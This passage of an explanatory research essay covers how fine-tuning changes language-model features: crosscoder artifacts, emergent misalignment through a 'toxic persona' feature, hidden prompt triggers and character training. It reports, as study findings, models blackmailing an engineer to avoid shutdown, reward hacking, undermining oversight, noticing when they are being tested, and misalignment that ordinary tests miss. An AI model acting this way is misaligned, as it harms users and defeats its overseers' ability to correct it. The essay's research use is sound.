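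A linear probe could still read the old answers from the fine-tuned models' activations. When Jain and colleagues removed a few weights or neurons, the models went back to the old task. Removing weights can't teach a model anything, so the ability must have survived fine-tuning. A few steps of training on the old data also restored the ability, but that might only mean that the old task is easy to relearn. Models trained on children's stories behaved similarly.

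If safety training suppresses a harmful behaviour by adding a wrapper, someone who later fine-tunes the model on an apparently unrelated task may remove the wrapper by accident. But the experiments used a low learning rate and tasks for which an old ability provided a shortcut, so they show that fine-tuning can hide an ability in this way, but not how often it does so in large models.

A model can also have an ability it doesn't use even without a wrapper. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two checkpoints of the open language model OLMo that both solved 3.5 percent of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one checkpoint solved 8.5 percent and the best run from the other solved 55 percent.

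They also compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from the start of the next stage, which used more carefully selected text. Both trained on the same written answers, with rewards assigned at random. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the difference must come from the networks. However, the later checkpoint also started with higher accuracy, 13.5 percent compared with 2.5. The pair with equal accuracy is therefore better evidence of an internal difference that current performance doesn't reveal, although that result comes only from the best runs. Neither comparison identifies the features responsible.

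### One dictionary for two models

To find out whether fine-tuning has created a feature or only changed an old one, researchers need to match features between the two models. A *crosscoder* does this with a sparse dictionary that both models share. For each input, it computes one strength fⱼ for every feature j from the two models' activations together. It then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own directions:

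h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ_base and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ_chat.

If a feature's direction has a length of zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature appears to exist only after fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had suggested that such features were concepts that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of them exist in both models, and that the crosscoder's own training objective makes them look new. To keep the number of active features low, that objective includes a penalty proportional to

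Σ fⱼ·(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖).

The penalty can reduce a feature's length to zero for the model where the feature is weaker, an effect that Minder and colleagues call *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With fⱼ = 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.8, the best length d minimises (1 − d)² + 0.8d for the chat model and (0.4 − d)² + 0.8d for the base model. This gives a length of 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, even though the base model has the feature.

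Features can also look new because of *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder lists one concept twice. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds a penalty of fⱼ·(1 + 1) = 2fⱼ. Two separate entries, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model, add the same total penalty, fⱼ + fⱼ, and give the same reconstruction. The objective therefore doesn't determine which version the crosscoder learns. This ambiguity comes from the crosscoder rather than the models, as with the different dictionaries for points on a circle. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features in their crosscoder whose directions were identical.

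A test called *latent scaling* checks whether a feature is specific to the chat model. It finds the multiple of the feature's direction in the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, and the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. If the first multiple divided by the second is near 0, only the chat model has the feature, and if it is near 1, both models have it. In a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the test.

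A version called BatchTopK largely avoids both problems. It allows only a fixed number of active features instead of penalising the lengths, so listing a concept twice uses up two places. This crosscoder still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal. Chat training had therefore added some features to the model, though fewer than the standard crosscoder had indicated.

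Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to compare checkpoints within a single pretraining run. They measured how much each feature helped a model choose the right verb form by estimating the effect of switching it off. The table gives each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect, for Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
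|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The letters "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular pieces of words mattered early on, and features for broader grammatical categories took over later. The model's accuracy rose from about 50 percent to above 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and was then stable, but the features behind its answers kept changing. The features' effects are reported as shares, so they don't show how large each effect was. These crosscoders also used the same kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. If it shrank a feature completely at one checkpoint, the feature's effect there would look like zero, so some features that seem to appear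 or vanish may only have become stronger or weaker.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best-known case of fine-tuning amplifying a feature was first observed as a surprising change in behaviour, called *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved.

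Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and first showed that the misalignment doesn't require insecure code. They wrote datasets of 6,000 questions each on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the incorrect answers, but not on the correct ones. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

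A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one after training on the bad advice, which suggests that the advice did more than undo safety training. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

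They looked for that representation by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared the average strength of each feature before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

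The most effective feature represents what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. In both cases, the researchers limited the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes rose before their behavioural tests detected a problem. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some misaligned reasoning models.

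Such a feature is useful in pretraining because a model has to predict what unpleasant characters will say. Fine-tuning on bad car advice doesn't require the model to become unpleasant about everything else, but a generally malicious character fits the data about as well as a narrow habit of giving bad advice about cars. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize a cow photographed on grass by either its shape or the background.

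Later work supports the claim that the feature exists before the misaligned fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned fine-tuning of four openly available models amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and suppressed features related to safety. Adding single features to aligned models raised their rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent, and steering misaligned models returned that rate almost to its original level. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

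*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. This is better evidence that they are a cause of misalignment than finding them in a model that is already misaligned. The paper also cites earlier work that found nearly the same direction in separately misaligned models.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a teacher trained on insecure code can also pass its misaligned character to a student through number sequences. But narrow training doesn't always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models deceived people and undermined oversight more often but did not become broadly misaligned.

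### Remedies that leave the behaviour behind triggers

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples was enough to stop its misaligned answers in their tests. They also found that mixing correct answers into the harmful data reduced the misalignment. Both results depend on which questions the model is asked afterwards.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked their test questions twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to write the answer inside a template for a Python string. The instruction is harmless but resembles the insecure training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

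| Model | Usual questions, mixtures with up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even when only 5 percent of the training mixture was insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers to prompts that used the template. A topic can also be the trigger. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but it gave one in 8.7 percent of cases to someone bored on a fishing trip.

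Training on good data afterwards had the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because their test questions didn't resemble code.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add a statement to the harmful training examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable, for instance because a teacher needs examples of insecure code. It prevented misalignment on the usual questions, but similar statements later triggered misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning. The remedies reduced how often triggered models misbehaved, and inoculation left less misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. A developer who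 relies on ordinary tests would still miss this remaining misalignment. The experiments measured only outputs, so they don't show whether the triggers work by activating the toxic persona feature.

### What changes when people use the model

Using a deployed model doesn't normally change its weights, but new inputs can activate features that had little or no activity before. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x − 5) and multiply the result by an outgoing weight of 3. If x never exceeded 4 in training, the neuron always output 0 and its weights received no gradient, so the outgoing weight may be left over from random initialization. If a user later supplies x = 7, the neuron outputs 2 and adds 6 to the network's output.

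In a language model, the gap is more likely to be between kinds of situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the tests they acted as agents with tools such as email. Anthropic's researchers think the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining, possibly from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. This fits the view in Anthropic's *persona selection model* that much of an assistant's human-like behaviour does not need to be instilled by developers.

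A model might also represent the difference between a test and real use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, they used this method to find cases where its activations indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and they checked the finding with independent methods. Like a probe's success, such a description doesn't show that the model uses the information. The steering experiments on GPT-4o are a better source of evidence from interventions on a commercial model.

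### How far character training carries over

Narrow harmful data can amplify a bad character, so good data might also strengthen a good one. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with *honeypots*, fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to 3 percent.

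A dataset that looked quite unlike the test, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, did better still. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment to about 1 percent, roughly matching the effect of 85 million tokens of honeypots. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles for its character, the rate was 19 percent. Training on the advice also improved the model's results in a separate, broader audit, while training directly on honeypots did not.

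Before any training on conversations, Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how the model predicts an AI will behave. They fine-tuned it on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that such documents affect what later training teaches. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents.

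But documents can change what a model says about a subject without changing how it later generalises. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the task) as acceptable. The model then defended this view in debates and when asked about it directly. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, which taught it to hack. If the model had really learned to treat hacking as harmless, learning to hack shouldn't have made it misaligned in other ways.

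Instead, the runs that started with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out a test on which the documents alone had already made the results somewhat worse. Stating in the training prompt that hacking was allowed did prevent the misalignment. When documents linked hacking to a new ethical stance, that link also carried over as intended, so the researchers conclude that adding an association is easier than overriding one that pretraining has established.

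Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about alignment training than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. According to Lindsey, it "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports partly agree, since Kutasov and colleagues' most obvious method, training on situations like the test, also failed to carry over. They succeeded with advice conversations as well as with documents and stories, but only after trying many versions of the data. They also used older models and tested mostly on one family of fictional dilemmas. Their results show that character training can affect behaviour in situations far from its examples, but Lindsey's judgement is probably the better guide to what happens when nobody has searched for the right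 data.

### One pretrained network at a time

Several of these experiments repeated the later stage of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds for each dataset, and all the incorrect datasets caused substantial misalignment. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs per condition. Dubiński and colleagues used three seeds for most mixtures, and six for some because the results for single questions were odd. With the Python template, misalignment on one question peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, and the extra seeds confirmed that this wasn't noise.

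The results of reinforcement learning can vary much more. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo checkpoint 32 times, each with a different seed, using random rewards and prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems was 20.5 percent before training and 68.5 percent after the best run.

However, within each experiment, these runs all started from the same pretrained network. The same is true of Prakash and colleagues' four models and Ward and colleagues' pair. Such studies can show that a feature exists in a particular model and affects its behavior, but they can't measure how much a second pretraining run would differ. Vetter and colleagues found similar persona features in four different models, which suggests that such features are common, as one would expect if they come from stories that appear in any large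 collection of web text. The run could still affect how strongly narrow fine-tuning amplifies these features and which prompts then trigger them. In the billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues compared, the pretraining run had a large effect on which disguised requests got past a model's refusals. Nobody has made this comparison for emergent misalignment.
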